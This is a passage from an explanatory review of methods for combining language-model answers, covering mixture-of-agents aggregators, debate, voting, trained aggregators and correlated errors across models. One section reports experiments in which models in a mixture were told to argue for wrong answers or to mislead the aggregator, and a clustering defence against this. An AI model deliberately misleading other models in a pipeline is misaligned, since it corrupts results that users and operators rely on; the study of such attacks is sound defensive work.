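Wu and colleagues also split the aggregator's work between two calls to Grok. The first wrote notes on the candidates' claims, disagreements and sources, and the second wrote the answer from the notes alone. This version kept 51.1% of the points that only one candidate made and scored 71.0, which is not clearly better than Claude Opus 5. It generated about three times as many tokens as the single call. On the 68 questions where both versions used the same labelled release of Grok, the single call scored 1.7 points higher,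 so the extra step has no proven advantage.

### How reading can go wrong

When every layer uses the same models, each second-layer model reads its own earlier answer among the candidates and may favour it. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) found that two reasoning models, QwQ-32B and a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, gave their own responses higher win rates than reference judgments did.

The opposite mistake, adopting a peer's answer too easily, can be more common. In *When Identity Skews Debate*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) showed each model its own previous answer and one from a peer. When the two differed, the model switched to the peer's answer more often than it kept its own in most combinations of four models and three benchmarks. For a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on a multiple-choice knowledge test, the gap between the two rates was 0.61. It fell to 0.02 when the researchers removed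 the labels showing which answer was the model's own. The numbered list in the MoA prompt already omits such labels, though a model might still recognise its own style.

Models may defer less to a specialist tool than to a peer. In *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools* (2026), language models diagnosed industrial faults with the help of a specialist system. When the specialist was right and the model alone was wrong, the combined output was still wrong in 140 of 295 cases. When the model alone was right and the specialist was wrong, the combined output was wrong in only 15 of 99. An operator can measure both rates on questions with known answers before deciding how much to trust an aggregator.

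Some aggregators largely ignore the attempts they are given. *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* (2026) reports that a model free to write its own synthesis tends to solve the problem again and give an answer that none of the attempts contained, often a wrong one. The paper's system instead makes the model select one attempt by number, with the attempts in random order. Wang and colleagues found selection worse than synthesis, but they tested it on open-ended requests. Several partly good answers to such a request can be combined into a better one, while numerical answers offer less to combine.

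Errors can also spread from layer to layer. Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic (2025) tested this in *This Is Your Doge, If It Please You*, using three models in the first layer, three in the second and one aggregator. The models took a reading-comprehension test, but the aggregator could not see the passage and had to rely on the other models. The researchers told some of those models that a wrong answer was correct, and they argued for it.

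With Llama 3.1 70B as the aggregator, accuracy was 97.4% when all six models had the right answer and 96.4% when one second-layer model had a wrong one. Accuracy fell to 87.2% when the whole second layer was misinformed and to 66.7% when the whole first layer was. First-layer errors did more damage because the second layer read them and passed them on. When the first layer was right, its answers made the misinformed second-layer models less persuasive. A single unintentional mistake may therefore do little harm, but a mistake shared by every model in the first layer can survive even if all later models have better information.

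Deliberate deception is more dangerous. On AlpacaEval, the same aggregator had a length-controlled win rate of 38.1% alone and 49.2% in the mixture. Instructing one second-layer model to mislead cut the mixture's rate to 37.9%. Wolf and colleagues raised it to 50.2% by converting the last set of candidate answers to numerical vectors, sorting them into two groups by similarity and discarding the smaller group. Like a majority vote, this defence would discard the right answer if most of the candidates were wrong.

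### Attention-MoA: commenting before revising

Ordinary MoA does not require any model to identify what is wrong with a particular answer. *Attention-MoA* (Wen, Wei and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese company Meituan, adds a round of comments. The name refers to attention, the mechanism by which a language model weighs earlier tokens, but the models here exchange written suggestions instead of numerical weights.

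One layer works as follows:

1. Each model answers the question.
2. Each model compares its answer with every other answer and writes suggestions for improving the other one. It also reviews its own.
3. Each model receives all the suggestions about its answer, decides which are reasonable and revises the answer.
4. A summarising model combines the revised answers.

The next layer starts from the question and this combined answer. From the second layer on, another call reads the combined answers from all the layers so far and writes the version that the system passes on, so later layers can use material that plain MoA would have lost. The same call can end the process early if the latest round brought no improvement.

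With five models, the first layer takes 36 calls (5 answers, 25 comments, 5 revisions and 1 summary). Five proposers and an aggregator take 6. Each later layer takes 37 calls, so five full layers take 184. The number of comments grows with the square of the number of models. If each model instead comments on all the others in a single call, the first layer takes 21 calls.

Wen and colleagues tested the design with Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1, Qwen-Max and DeepSeek-V3.1. Claude also wrote the summaries. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval, where Claude alone scored 73.5%. Each score in the table is for a combined answer, so even a single layer includes an aggregator.

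| System | Layers | Tokens per question | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain MoA | 1 | 44,000 | 84.6% |
| Plain MoA | 3 | 287,000 | 88.6% |
| Plain MoA | 5 | 523,000 | 87.9% |
| Attention-MoA, no cache | 1 | 285,000 | 89.5% |
| Attention-MoA, with cache | 1 | 204,000 | 89.5% |
| Attention-MoA, with cache and early stopping | 5 | 1,061,000 | 90.2% |
| Attention-MoA, with cache | 5 | 1,189,000 | 91.2% |

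The headline result, 91.2% against 88.6% for the best plain MoA, compares systems whose token use differs by a factor of four. When both use about 285,000 tokens, the gap is 0.9 points, which could easily be chance on 805 instructions. Caching reduces the cost of the commenting system because many of its prompts begin with the same text, but the plain MoA figures don't include any saving from caching. For most uses, the most striking result is in the first row, where one ordinary round of reading gained 11 points over Claude alone. The most expensive system added less than seven more points and used 27 times as many tokens.

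The choice of aggregator mattered more than the extra layers. With all five models contributing, the win rate was 91.2% when Claude combined the answers and 78.3% with the weakest aggregator, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Like WizardLM in 2024, Gemini 2.5 Pro was a strong model but poor at combining other models' answers.

There is some evidence that the comments remove errors. In a chess problem asking for checkmate in one move, plain MoA recommended moving the queen through a bishop, which is illegal. Attention-MoA ruled out the same move because the bishop was in the way, and found the mate. Wen and colleagues also had Claude compare Qwen-Max's first answers with its revised ones on all 805 instructions. Claude judged that the revision corrected an error in 46 cases (5.7%) and improved an answer with no obvious error in another 107. The comparison did not count errors that the revisions introduced,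 and Claude had written some of the comments itself, so the net benefit may be smaller.

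## Combining rival solutions to a problem with one right answer

When a problem has one right answer, a model that reads the traces has to be more accurate than a simple vote count. It can recover a right answer that only a few traces reached, but it can also reject a right answer that won the vote.

### When reading can beat counting

Suppose the problem is to count the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 that are divisible by 3 or by 5. There are 333 multiples of 3 and 200 multiples of 5. Five of seven traces add these and answer 533. The other two also subtract the 66 multiples of 15, which the sum counts twice, and answer 467. A majority vote returns 533. An aggregator can compare the traces, find that only two include the subtraction, and test whether it is needed. Checking 15, which is a multiple of both 3 and 5, shows that it is, regardless of how many traces left it out.

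Suppose seven traces from Llama 3.1 8B answer the earlier question about who wrote *Intensity*. Five name Stephen King, two correctly name Dean Koontz, and none gives a reason that a reader could check. If the aggregator is the same model, it already leans towards King, and the five matching answers in its prompt push it further that way. It will probably answer King, as a majority vote would, but use more compute.

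Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, split the gain over a vote into three parts:

gain = H × R + M × I − V × L.

H is the share of questions where at least one trace is right but the vote is wrong, and R is the fraction of these that the reader answers correctly. M is the share of questions where no trace is right, and I is the fraction of these that the reader answers correctly. V is the accuracy of the vote, and L is the fraction of right votes that the reader overturns.

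If the vote is right on 70% of questions and H and M are 15% each, a reader that recovers 40% of H and solves 10% of M gains 7.5 points. If it also overturns 5% of the right votes, it loses 3.5 points, for a net gain of 4. If it overturned 11% of them, it would do slightly worse than the vote. Right votes usually far outnumber recoverable questions, so overturning even a small share of them matters.

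### AggLM: training a model to aggregate

In *The Majority is not always right*, Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, AggLM, to do this job. It reads a problem and eight candidate solutions, then writes a final solution. They prompt it to fix mistakes, fill gaps and combine useful ideas, with a warning that any, all or none of the candidates may be correct.

The training data came from about 40,000 mathematics problems with known answers. Qwen3-1.7B wrote 128 solutions to each problem, and the researchers divided these into 16 sets of eight. They called a set hard if its most common answer was wrong and easy otherwise. They kept all the hard sets and added half as many easy ones. They then used reinforcement learning to train a second copy of Qwen3-1.7B to aggregate the solutions in a set. This copy wrote eight answers for each set. Each answer received a reward of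 1 if correct and 0 if not, and training made the better answers in the group more likely.

The table gives accuracy with eight candidates per question. The untrained aggregator is Qwen3-1.7B with the same prompt.

| Candidates from | Contest | One trace | Vote | Untrained aggregator | AggLM | At least one right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | AIME 2024 | 50.9% | 67.9% | 63.6% | 70.7% | 76.5% |
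| Qwen3-1.7B | AIME 2025 | 35.7% | 45.9% | 44.9% | 50.0% | 61.4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | HMMT 2024 | 22.5% | 29.0% | 29.5% | 33.3% | 36.7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | HMMT 2025 | 22.8% | 26.7% | 27.9% | 32.1% | 44.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | AIME 2024 | 74.2% | 81.6% | 79.9% | 82.4% | 85.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | AIME 2025 | 69.3% | 78.7% | 76.7% | 79.7% | 83.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | HMMT 2024 | 41.6% | 44.6% | 48.6% | 53.0% | 61.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | HMMT 2025 | 46.0% | 56.4% | 57.6% | 60.7% | 65.5% |

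Without training, the aggregator scored lower than the vote on both AIME contests and higher on both HMMT contests. AggLM, the trained aggregator, beat the vote on all four, even when the candidates came from a model almost five times its size. Because the contests are small, the researchers averaged over 16 sets of candidates per problem to reduce noise.

AggLM gained most over the vote when the largest group of matching answers was small, and did about as well as the vote when most candidates agreed. The mix of training examples also mattered. Accuracy on AIME 2025 was 46.1% after training on hard sets alone, 46.7% with every available set, and 48.7% to 50.0% with hard sets plus a moderate number of easy ones. Training only on hard sets never rewards the model for agreeing with a correct majority, and training mostly on easy sets gives it little incentive to learn anything else.

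Training the solution-writing model on the same problems raised its accuracy on AIME 2025 only from 35.7% to 37.2%, so extra mathematics training alone does not explain the improvement. A single model trained both to write solutions and to combine them aggregated almost as well as AggLM, at 49.4%.

AggLM generated about 3,200 tokens per AIME 2025 problem, compared with 10,600 for a candidate solution. On three of the four contests, using AggLM once to combine eight candidates beat a vote over 16 candidates and took about half as many tokens.

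AggLM also produced some answers that no candidate had given. Zhao and colleagues report a geometry problem on which all eight candidates were wrong, with answers including 15, 28 and 508. AggLM calculated 510. Its output discussed switching to 508 because a candidate had given that answer, but its final answer was 510, which was correct.

Wen, Su and colleagues (2025), in *ParaThinker*, used supervised training instead. Their model learned from sets of traces written by a stronger model, and it both writes and merges the parallel traces. The merging stage reuses the traces' KV caches, and a learned label marks which trace each token came from. Averaged over four mathematics benchmarks, the method scored 4.3 points higher than a majority vote with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 2.0 points higher with a 7-billion-parameter one.

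### Recursive Self-Aggregation

An aggregator that reads all the candidates at once can take in only as many as fit in its prompt. Venkatraman, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Self-Aggregation Unlocks Deep Thinking in Large Language Models*, avoid this by combining small groups repeatedly. Their method, RSA, needs no training:

1. The model answers the question N times.
2. The software draws N random groups of K answers from this pool.
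3. For each group, the model reads the K answers and writes an improved one. The N new answers replace the old pool.
4. After T rounds of grouping and rewriting, the software returns one answer from the pool at random, or takes a vote.

The main experiments used N = 16, K = 4 and T = 10. With these settings, a right answer can spread even when it starts in the minority. If two of the 16 answers are right, a random group of four contains at least one of them 45% of the time. Suppose the model never finds the right answer in a group that lacks it. The share of right answers then grows on average if the model recovers the right answer in more than 28% of the groups that contain it, because 0.45 × 0.28 is about 2/16. Below that rate, the right answer tends to die out.

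The table compares RSA with a vote, each using 160 answers generated by Qwen3-4B-Instruct. The two Reasoning Gym sets contain puzzles, and SuperGPQA contains graduate-level multiple-choice questions.

| Benchmark | One answer | Vote over 160 | One round with K = 4 | RSA, ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 43.9% | 68.3% | 56.5% | 73.2% |
| HMMT 2025 | 27.2% | 35.0% | 36.2% | 47.6% |
| Reasoning Gym, games | 53.9% | 65.2% | 65.2% | 69.0% |
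| Reasoning Gym, cognition and ARC | 42.3% | 46.1% | 48.6% | 52.0% |
| SuperGPQA | 41.9% | 48.2% | 45.9% | 47.4% |

One round of reading scored 12 points lower than voting on AIME, but it combined only four answers, while the vote counted 160. Ten rounds scored higher than voting on every benchmark except SuperGPQA, where the questions depend more on recalled facts and offer fewer steps to check. For the same number of answers, RSA needs more computation than voting because it reads four earlier answers for each new one, and it takes longer because its rounds run one after another.

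Increasing K from one to two brought the largest improvement, and values above three added little on most tasks. As the rounds continued, the average accuracy of the answers approached the chance that the pool contained at least one right answer. A larger pool raised this limit but needed more rounds, or larger groups, to reach it.

RSA raised Gemini 3 Flash's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 37.8% to 59.3%, although the model could read only summaries of its earlier reasoning. This result beat the then-current version of Gemini 3 Deep Think at about a tenth of the cost.

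Ordinary reinforcement learning can make a model worse at combining candidate solutions. When Venkatraman and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B only to solve problems directly, its results with RSA fell on four of five benchmarks. When they added training prompts that contained four candidate solutions, it did better than the original model on every benchmark except AIME 2025.

### Debate in rounds

RSA doesn't track which copy of the model wrote each answer. In a debate, each copy, or agent, keeps its own answer and decides whether to change it. In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023), each agent answered alone, read the others' responses and wrote an updated answer. The agents could repeat this for several rounds. They usually ended in agreement, and a vote settled any remaining differences.

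In one of their examples, two agents had to find the total number of gems in a chest with 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One agent answered 225 and the other gave the correct answer, 595. After reading the second solution, the first agent corrected the number of rubies but miscounted the emeralds and answered 560. A round later, it wrote that it agreed with the other agent and answered 595. It is hard to tell from the text alone whether it checked the calculation or deferred to the other agent.

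Du and colleagues found that debate among three copies of ChatGPT scored 81.8% on arithmetic expressions, compared with 69.0% for a vote over three answers. On GSM8K the scores were 85.0% and 81.0%, a gap no larger than the stated uncertainty of about four points on each score. They also found cases where every agent started with a wrong answer and the debate ended with the right one.

### How much of the gain comes from the vote

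A debate that ends in a vote mixes the effect of debating with the effect of voting. To separate them, Choi, Zhu and Li (*Debate or Vote*, 2025) took one vote on five agents' first answers and another after the debate. Their seven benchmarks covered arithmetic, word problems, medicine, logic, common sense and judgments about helpful or harmless replies.

| Average accuracy | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
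|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote, no debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Two rounds of debate, then vote | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Five rounds of debate, then vote | 70.5% | 67.6% |

In these versions, every agent read all the others' responses. Letting agents read only some of them, or having one agent combine them, did not beat the vote on average either. Debate and voting gave similar results with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and with GPT-4.

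Qwen's deficit came entirely from arithmetic and GSM8K. On the other five benchmarks together, two rounds of debate scored about a point higher than the vote. On arithmetic, the agents averaged 81% working alone but only 54% in the first recorded round of debate. The 512-token response limit may have contributed to this drop. The result is therefore good evidence that debate is unreliable, but weaker evidence that it adds nothing.

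The researchers also found that faulty answer extraction could make debate look better than voting. With the extraction method from the 2023 work, debate scored 75.3% on GSM8K and the vote scored 67.0%. When the researchers told the agents to put the final answer in a fixed format, the vote scored 94.0% and debate scored 88.7%.

Their theory models each agent's belief as a set of counts, one for each possible answer. The agent gives an answer with a probability equal to its share of the counts, then adds one count for every answer it reads. Suppose each of five agents starts with three counts for the right answer and two for a wrong one, a belief of 0.6 in the right answer. On average, three of the five answers will be right, so the expected new belief is (3 + 3)/(5 + 5), or 0.6 again. In one debate all five answers may be right and belief rises to 0.8, and in another only one is right and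 it falls to 0.4. A quantity whose expected next value equals its current value is a martingale:

E[pₜ] = pₜ₋₁,

where pₜ is the belief in the right answer after round t, and the expectation takes everything up to round t − 1 as known. The result holds when the average belief of the agents being read equals the reader's own.

The model also suggests how debate can do worse than voting. When five independent agents choose between two answers and each is right 60% of the time, their majority vote is right 68.3% of the time. If they debate until they all agree and their average accuracy stays at 60%, the group is right only 60% of the time, because their answers are no longer independent.

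### Replies to the neutral model

In the neutral model, agents count the answers they read without judging them. Much of the later work studies agents that can tell good reasoning from bad. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) proves that belief in the right answer tends to rise if agents give more weight to confident answers and confidence goes with correctness. It also notes that more varied first answers can raise the starting chance of success without changing the dynamics of the debate. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) argues that training can produce the same tendency by making each agent's private critique favour the truth. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) describes an earlier theorem by Hu and colleagues that gives conditions under which debate beats a vote. These results are compatible with those of the neutral model because they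 start from different assumptions.

Choi and colleagues tried to make debate drift toward right answers. In one version, an agent kept its answer if it matched the previous round's majority. In another, it adopted the majority answer 30% of the time. Both improved on ordinary debate but fell just short of the plain vote's 76.9% average. Using the answer key to lock in right answers did much better, averaging about 82% to 84%. Agents in a debate find right answers that they later abandon, and these answers are hard to recognise without the key.

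*When Debate Helps* offers more direct evidence that agents can respond to the quality of reasoning. In its experiments, an agent saw a peer's correct or incorrect reasoning on the same question, matched for length and with every stated answer removed. The experiments used two models, Qwen3-4B and OLMo 3 7B, and two benchmarks. In all four combinations of model and benchmark, correct reasoning favoured the right answer more than incorrect reasoning did. The smallest average effect corresponds to multiplying the right answer's odds by about seven.

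Another test applied the same final step, a vote followed by a judge, before and after the debate. Judging the first answers raised average accuracy only from 76.1% to 76.5%, while judging after three rounds gave 78.5%, so the debate added about two points. But debate reduced OLMo's accuracy on MATH-500, even though the vote had missed a right answer among the candidates on 3% to 6% of questions.

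The same work compared ordinary debate among four agents with a vote over 20 answers. With Qwen3-4B, debate averaged 74.8% and the vote 71.6%. Most of that gap came from a set of 60 moral reasoning questions, on which debate scored 50% and the vote 30%. Without that set, the gap is about 0.8 points.

### Giving in to the majority

The count model describes agents that treat each peer's answer as evidence. Real language models can also give up an answer because everyone else disagrees. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) presented 12 open models with seven identical wrong answers from peers. The models switched from their own answer to the peers' wrong one in 13.3% of trials when they answered directly, and in 6.7% when they wrote out their reasoning first. Llama 3.2 3B switched in 40.8% of trials, while no other model exceeded 16.9%.

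Meaningless group labels changed how often a model adopted its peers' wrong answer. When a prompt placed the model in "Group Blue", it did so 16.4% of the time if the peers were also Blue and 4.2% if they were Green. Adding one peer with the right answer made no clear difference when that peer belonged to the same group as the majority. In Asch's experiments with people, one ally who gave the right answer reduced conformity from about 32% to 5.5%. Written reasoning removed most of the labels' effect, but leaving them out of a debate prompt is safer.

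A model can give in to the majority without losing the information behind its first answer. *Silent Dissent* (2026) examined the internal activations of four models on questions that depend on an unstated intermediate fact. When the prompt no longer showed their earlier answers, agents that joined the majority still represented the original fact internally. Hiding the earlier answer also raised Qwen3.5-4B's rate of giving in from 8% to 89%. An operator should therefore keep each agent's earlier answer in its prompt, though *When Identity Skews Debate* suggests not labeling it as the agent's own.

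### Counting the changes

Agreement after a debate does not show that the debate helped. To test whether it did, an operator needs to compare each agent's answers before and after on questions with known answers, counting changes from wrong to right and from right to wrong. The operator also needs a control in which agents are simply asked to think again, because models often change their answers in response to that alone.

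In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested five GPT-4o agents on 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of a standard multiple-choice knowledge test. On 1,040 questions where the agents disagreed, each agent answered again under three conditions: without seeing its peers' answers, after seeing their answers, and after seeing their answers and reasoning. Agents changed 37% of their answers even without seeing their peers' answers.

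| Change | Asked to reconsider alone | Adopted after seeing peers' answers | Adopted only with peers' reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong to right | 727 | 349 | 146 |
| Right to wrong | 452 | 295 | 166 |
| Wrong to another wrong answer | 744 | 316 | 175 |

The middle column includes only agents that kept their answer when reconsidering alone, and the last column only those that also kept it after seeing their peers' answers. In this last group, peers' reasoning changed slightly more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

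These counts depend on how often a peer has a right answer to copy. Almost half of the agents that started wrong and did not change their answer on their own had no peer with the right answer. When the researchers constructed the peer answers, accuracy was 5.6% with no right peers out of four, 14.0% with one, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three. A lone right answer rarely prevailed, so this debate behaved much like a vote. An operator can account for this by dividing wrong-to-right changes by the number of wrong agents that had a right peer, and by grouping the results by how many peers agreed with the agent's first answer.

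Corrections to the group's final answer should be counted separately, since several agents may correct themselves and still be outvoted. In the same experiment, the initial vote scored 76.2%. When agents reconsidered alone, they corrected 130 group answers and spoiled 75, which raised accuracy to 77.35%. Compared with that result, reading peers' reasoning corrected 107 group answers and spoiled 107, so it used more tokens for the same accuracy. As a rough test, an operator should treat a change as more than luck only if the difference between the two counts exceeds twice the square root of their sum. The net gain of 55 answers from reconsidering alone passes this test.

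If a debate changes as many votes from right to wrong as from wrong to right, making the agents less likely to change their answers may not help. Hao and colleagues tested an intervention that reduced peer influence regardless of which answer was right. It prevented both harmful and useful changes, and accuracy did not detectably improve.

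## One model sampled repeatedly, or several different models

The answers used in a vote or by an aggregator can come from one model or several. If a model makes the same mistake almost every time, sampling it more often won't correct the majority answer, but another model may get that question right. If three models each answer 80% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly and their errors are independent, a majority vote among them is right 89.6% of the time.

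Mixing models can lower accuracy because the others are usually weaker than the best one. If the best model is right 80% of the time and two others are right 60% of the time, a majority vote is right only 74.4% of the time, even with independent errors. Two equally accurate weaker models would each have to be right more than two-thirds of the time for the vote to beat the best model alone. An aggregator that reads the answers can give less weight to a weak one, but only if it can detect the weakness.

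### Self-MoA

In *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) kept the MoA prompt but took every candidate answer from one strong model, which they call Self-MoA. They tested it on AlpacaEval with the six open models from the original work and Qwen1.5-110B as the aggregator. Combining six samples from WizardLM, the best individual model of the six, gave a length-controlled win rate of 65.7%, compared with 59.1% for combining one answer from each model. Self-MoA roughly matched the original three-layer mixture with seven calls instead of 13.

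The gap was almost the same (60.2% versus 53.8%) when the last model picked the most consistent candidate instead of writing a new answer, so better candidates helped with either method.

To measure correctness, the researchers chose three small models with different strengths. Qwen2-7B was the best of the three on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, Qwen2-Math-7B on MATH, and DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite on CRUX, which asks for the inputs or outputs of short Python functions. The researchers tested 13 mixtures of six answers, always with Qwen2-7B as the aggregator.

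| | MMLU | CRUX | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model for the task, one answer | 66.2% | 49.5% | 69.6% |
| Best of the 13 mixtures | 68.9% | 47.0% | 67.6% |
| Six samples from the task's best model, same aggregator | 69.0% | 50.8% | 68.4% |
| Samples from the task's best model, which also aggregates | 69.0% | 52.6% | 69.8% |

With the same aggregator, repeatedly sampling the best model for each task beat all 13 mixtures on every benchmark, though by only 0.1 points on MMLU. On MATH, Qwen2-7B was such a weak aggregator that combining six answers from the stronger mathematics model gave a worse result than one answer from that model.

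This comparison assumes that each question's benchmark is known. Li and colleagues also built a task that favours mixing, with unlabelled questions drawn equally from all three benchmarks. Six samples from DeepSeek-Coder, the best model on average, scored 59.69%. Two mixtures of DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2-Math scored 0.17 and 0.35 points higher. When the researchers reweighted the benchmarks so that CRUX, where scores varied most, did not dominate, the margins grew to 0.59 and 0.71 points. These gains are still small, and they come from the best two of 13 attempts.

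Using the right model for each benchmark, with the same aggregator, gave a score of 62.7%, three points above DeepSeek-Coder alone. Separating mathematics from code is easy, but choosing among general-purpose models is much harder. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested four routers, which are programs that decide which model should answer, on a pool of 15 recent models. The best router scored 90.6% and the best single model 90.1%. That 0.5-point gain was about 9% of what a perfect choice on every question would have added.

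### Why the original experiment favoured mixing

Wang and colleagues had reported the opposite result, with 61.3% for six different proposers and 56.7% for six samples from one model, which they did not name. Li and colleagues suggest that this model was a weaker proposer than WizardLM, and other figures in Wang and colleagues' paper support this. Qwen1.5-110B also scored 56.7% as the only proposer, so it was probably the unnamed model. WizardLM scored 63.8% in the same role, higher than the six different proposers.

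Both sets of results therefore favour repeated WizardLM samples over the six-model mixture, by 6.6 points in Li and colleagues' experiment and 2.5 in the original figures. Most of the difference between these margins comes from the mixture's score, which was 59.1% in the later work and 61.3% in the original, although both used the same models and aggregator.

### Measuring quality and diversity

Li and colleagues measured the quality of a set of proposers by their average accuracy. They measured diversity with the Vendi Score, which estimates how many effectively different answers a set contains. The software calculates the similarity between every pair of n answers, arranges the results in a matrix and divides it by n. If λᵢ are the eigenvalues of that matrix, the score is

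VS = exp( −Σᵢ λᵢ log λᵢ ).

Six identical answers score 1, and six answers with nothing in common score 6. Two groups of three identical answers score 2 if the groups have nothing in common.

By varying the proposers and using five temperatures from 0.5 to 1.2, the researchers obtained about 70 combinations per benchmark, or more than 200 experiments in all. They then fitted the formula

t = αq + βd + γ,

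where t is the accuracy after aggregation, and q and d are quality and diversity, each in standard deviations from its mean.

| Benchmark | Effect of quality, α | Effect of diversity, β | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 2.6 points | 1.8 points | 77% |
| CRUX | 4.5 points | 1.4 points | 69% |
| MATH | 4.7 points | 2.8 points | 76% |

Quality and diversity both helped, but more diverse sets usually included weaker models. The best results came from sets with high quality and fairly low diversity. The size of these effects depends on the models tested. On MATH, one of the three models was almost 16 points better than the other two, so one standard deviation of quality was a large difference. Among models of similar accuracy, diversity would account for more of the difference in results.

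Li and colleagues tried one such pair, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2-7B, which both score about 66% on MMLU. With Qwen2-7B as the aggregator, the score was 71.3% with six Llama answers, 70.7% with three answers from each model, and 69.0% with six Qwen answers. It would have been hard to predict from the models' individual scores that Llama would be the better proposer, and mixing the two avoided most of the loss from using only Qwen answers.

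In another test, Qwen2-7B first combined 30 of its own answers in small batches, carrying each combined answer into the next batch. Adding Llama's answers then raised accuracy by about two points, but adding answers from DeepSeek-Coder, which scored five points lower than Qwen2-7B on this benchmark, lowered it by more than 1.5 points.

Chen found a similar contrast. Over all 455 groups of three models from the pool of 15, a plain vote averaged 10 points below the group's best member on MMLU-Pro and two points below on an easier set of questions. Among six models of similar accuracy, combining answers from three different models beat combining three samples from the best one by an average of 2.7 points, and did better in all 60 random divisions of the data. On MATH-500, the gain was two points and not statistically significant.

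### How often different models share a wrong answer

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both answered a question incorrectly. On the HELM leaderboard, with 71 models and four-option questions, they did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

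On the Hugging Face data, with other factors held equal, models from the same company agreed on errors 6.6 percentage points more often, and models with the same architecture 7.6 points more often. More accurate models also shared more errors, even across companies and architectures. One pair on HELM, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two. Choosing models from different companies therefore doesn't guarantee different errors.

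Recent models show the same problem on specialist questions. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models failing a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, though on multiple-choice questions some of these will be lucky guesses.

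In a much smaller comparison, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* found that GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude models consistently gave some of the same wrong answers. All four models were wrong on six of 46 GPQA questions. Flawed questions may explain part of this, since models that are right will appear to share an error if the answer key is wrong.

Even a real drop in the correlation between errors may help little. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had pairs of models judge whether claims were true. If the two models accept fractions p₁ and p₂ of the false claims, and ρ is the correlation between these errors, both accept the same false claim with probability

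p₁p₂ + ρ √( p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂) ).

If two models each accept 25% of false claims and the correlation between their errors (ρ) is 0.36, both will accept 13.0% of false claims. Replacing the second model with a less similar one, so that ρ falls to 0.26, reduces this to 11.1%. But if the replacement accepts 30% of false claims, both models will accept 12.7%, and most of the benefit is lost.

Their measurements on 15 open models followed this pattern. They used simple classifiers to read each model's judgment from its internal activations. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate of shared acceptance fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation also fell, but shared acceptance rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

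### When every model fails

Chen uses β for the fraction of questions that every model in a pool gets wrong, so the accuracy of a vote or router cannot exceed 1 − β. An aggregator that writes its own answer can exceed this limit, but the council experiment described earlier suggests that it rarely adds much beyond what the candidates supplied.

The overlap between pairs of models does not determine β. In the following example, three models answer four yes-or-no questions. Each model is wrong on two of them, and each pair shares exactly one error.

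| | Model 1 is wrong on | Model 2 is wrong on | Model 3 is wrong on | At least one right | Vote right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pool A | 1 and 2 | 1 and 3 | 1 and 4 | 75% | 75% |
| Pool B | 1 and 2 | 1 and 3 | 2 and 3 | 100% | 25% |

Pool B has the higher limit, but its vote is much less accurate because two of its models are wrong together on three of the questions. An operator therefore needs to measure both the limit and the accuracy of the method actually used.

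In Chen's tests, all 67 models failed on the same 5.2% of MATH-500 questions. The best model scored 83.6%, so a perfect router could have gained 11.2 points. For every four-option GPQA question, at least one of 52 models was right. When Chen removed the options and asked for free-text answers, all the models failed on the same 10 of 79 questions. A router's limit on multiple-choice questions may look high simply because at least one model in a large pool will usually guess correctly.

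### Tests of larger and more recent pools

*Mo' Models, Mo' Problems* (Marjanović, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared eight ways to choose pools from 23 models, including by size, accuracy and variety of errors. Each pool was combined with a router, a vote or a judge model that picked one answer. Larger pools nearly always did worse relative to their best member. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, pools from a single model family, especially Google's Gemma 4, gave the most reliable gains.

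The comparison was demanding because the best single model could also answer five times. On this exam, its accuracy rose from 29.4% with one answer to 32.2% with a vote over five, and a single model reached 36.5% when the judge picked among its five answers. The software grouped free-text answers by similarity before voting, which may have disadvantaged mixed pools if different models worded the same answer differently.

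Developers' published descriptions of their models were a poor guide to which ones would complement one another. Versions of Llama 3.1 8B specialised in physics and chemistry did worse than the general version, even in their own subjects.

Some results strongly favour mixing models. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) reports that a mixture of three models beat the best single model on a formal logic benchmark whenever there were at least four agents. With eight agents, the gap reached 14.3 points.

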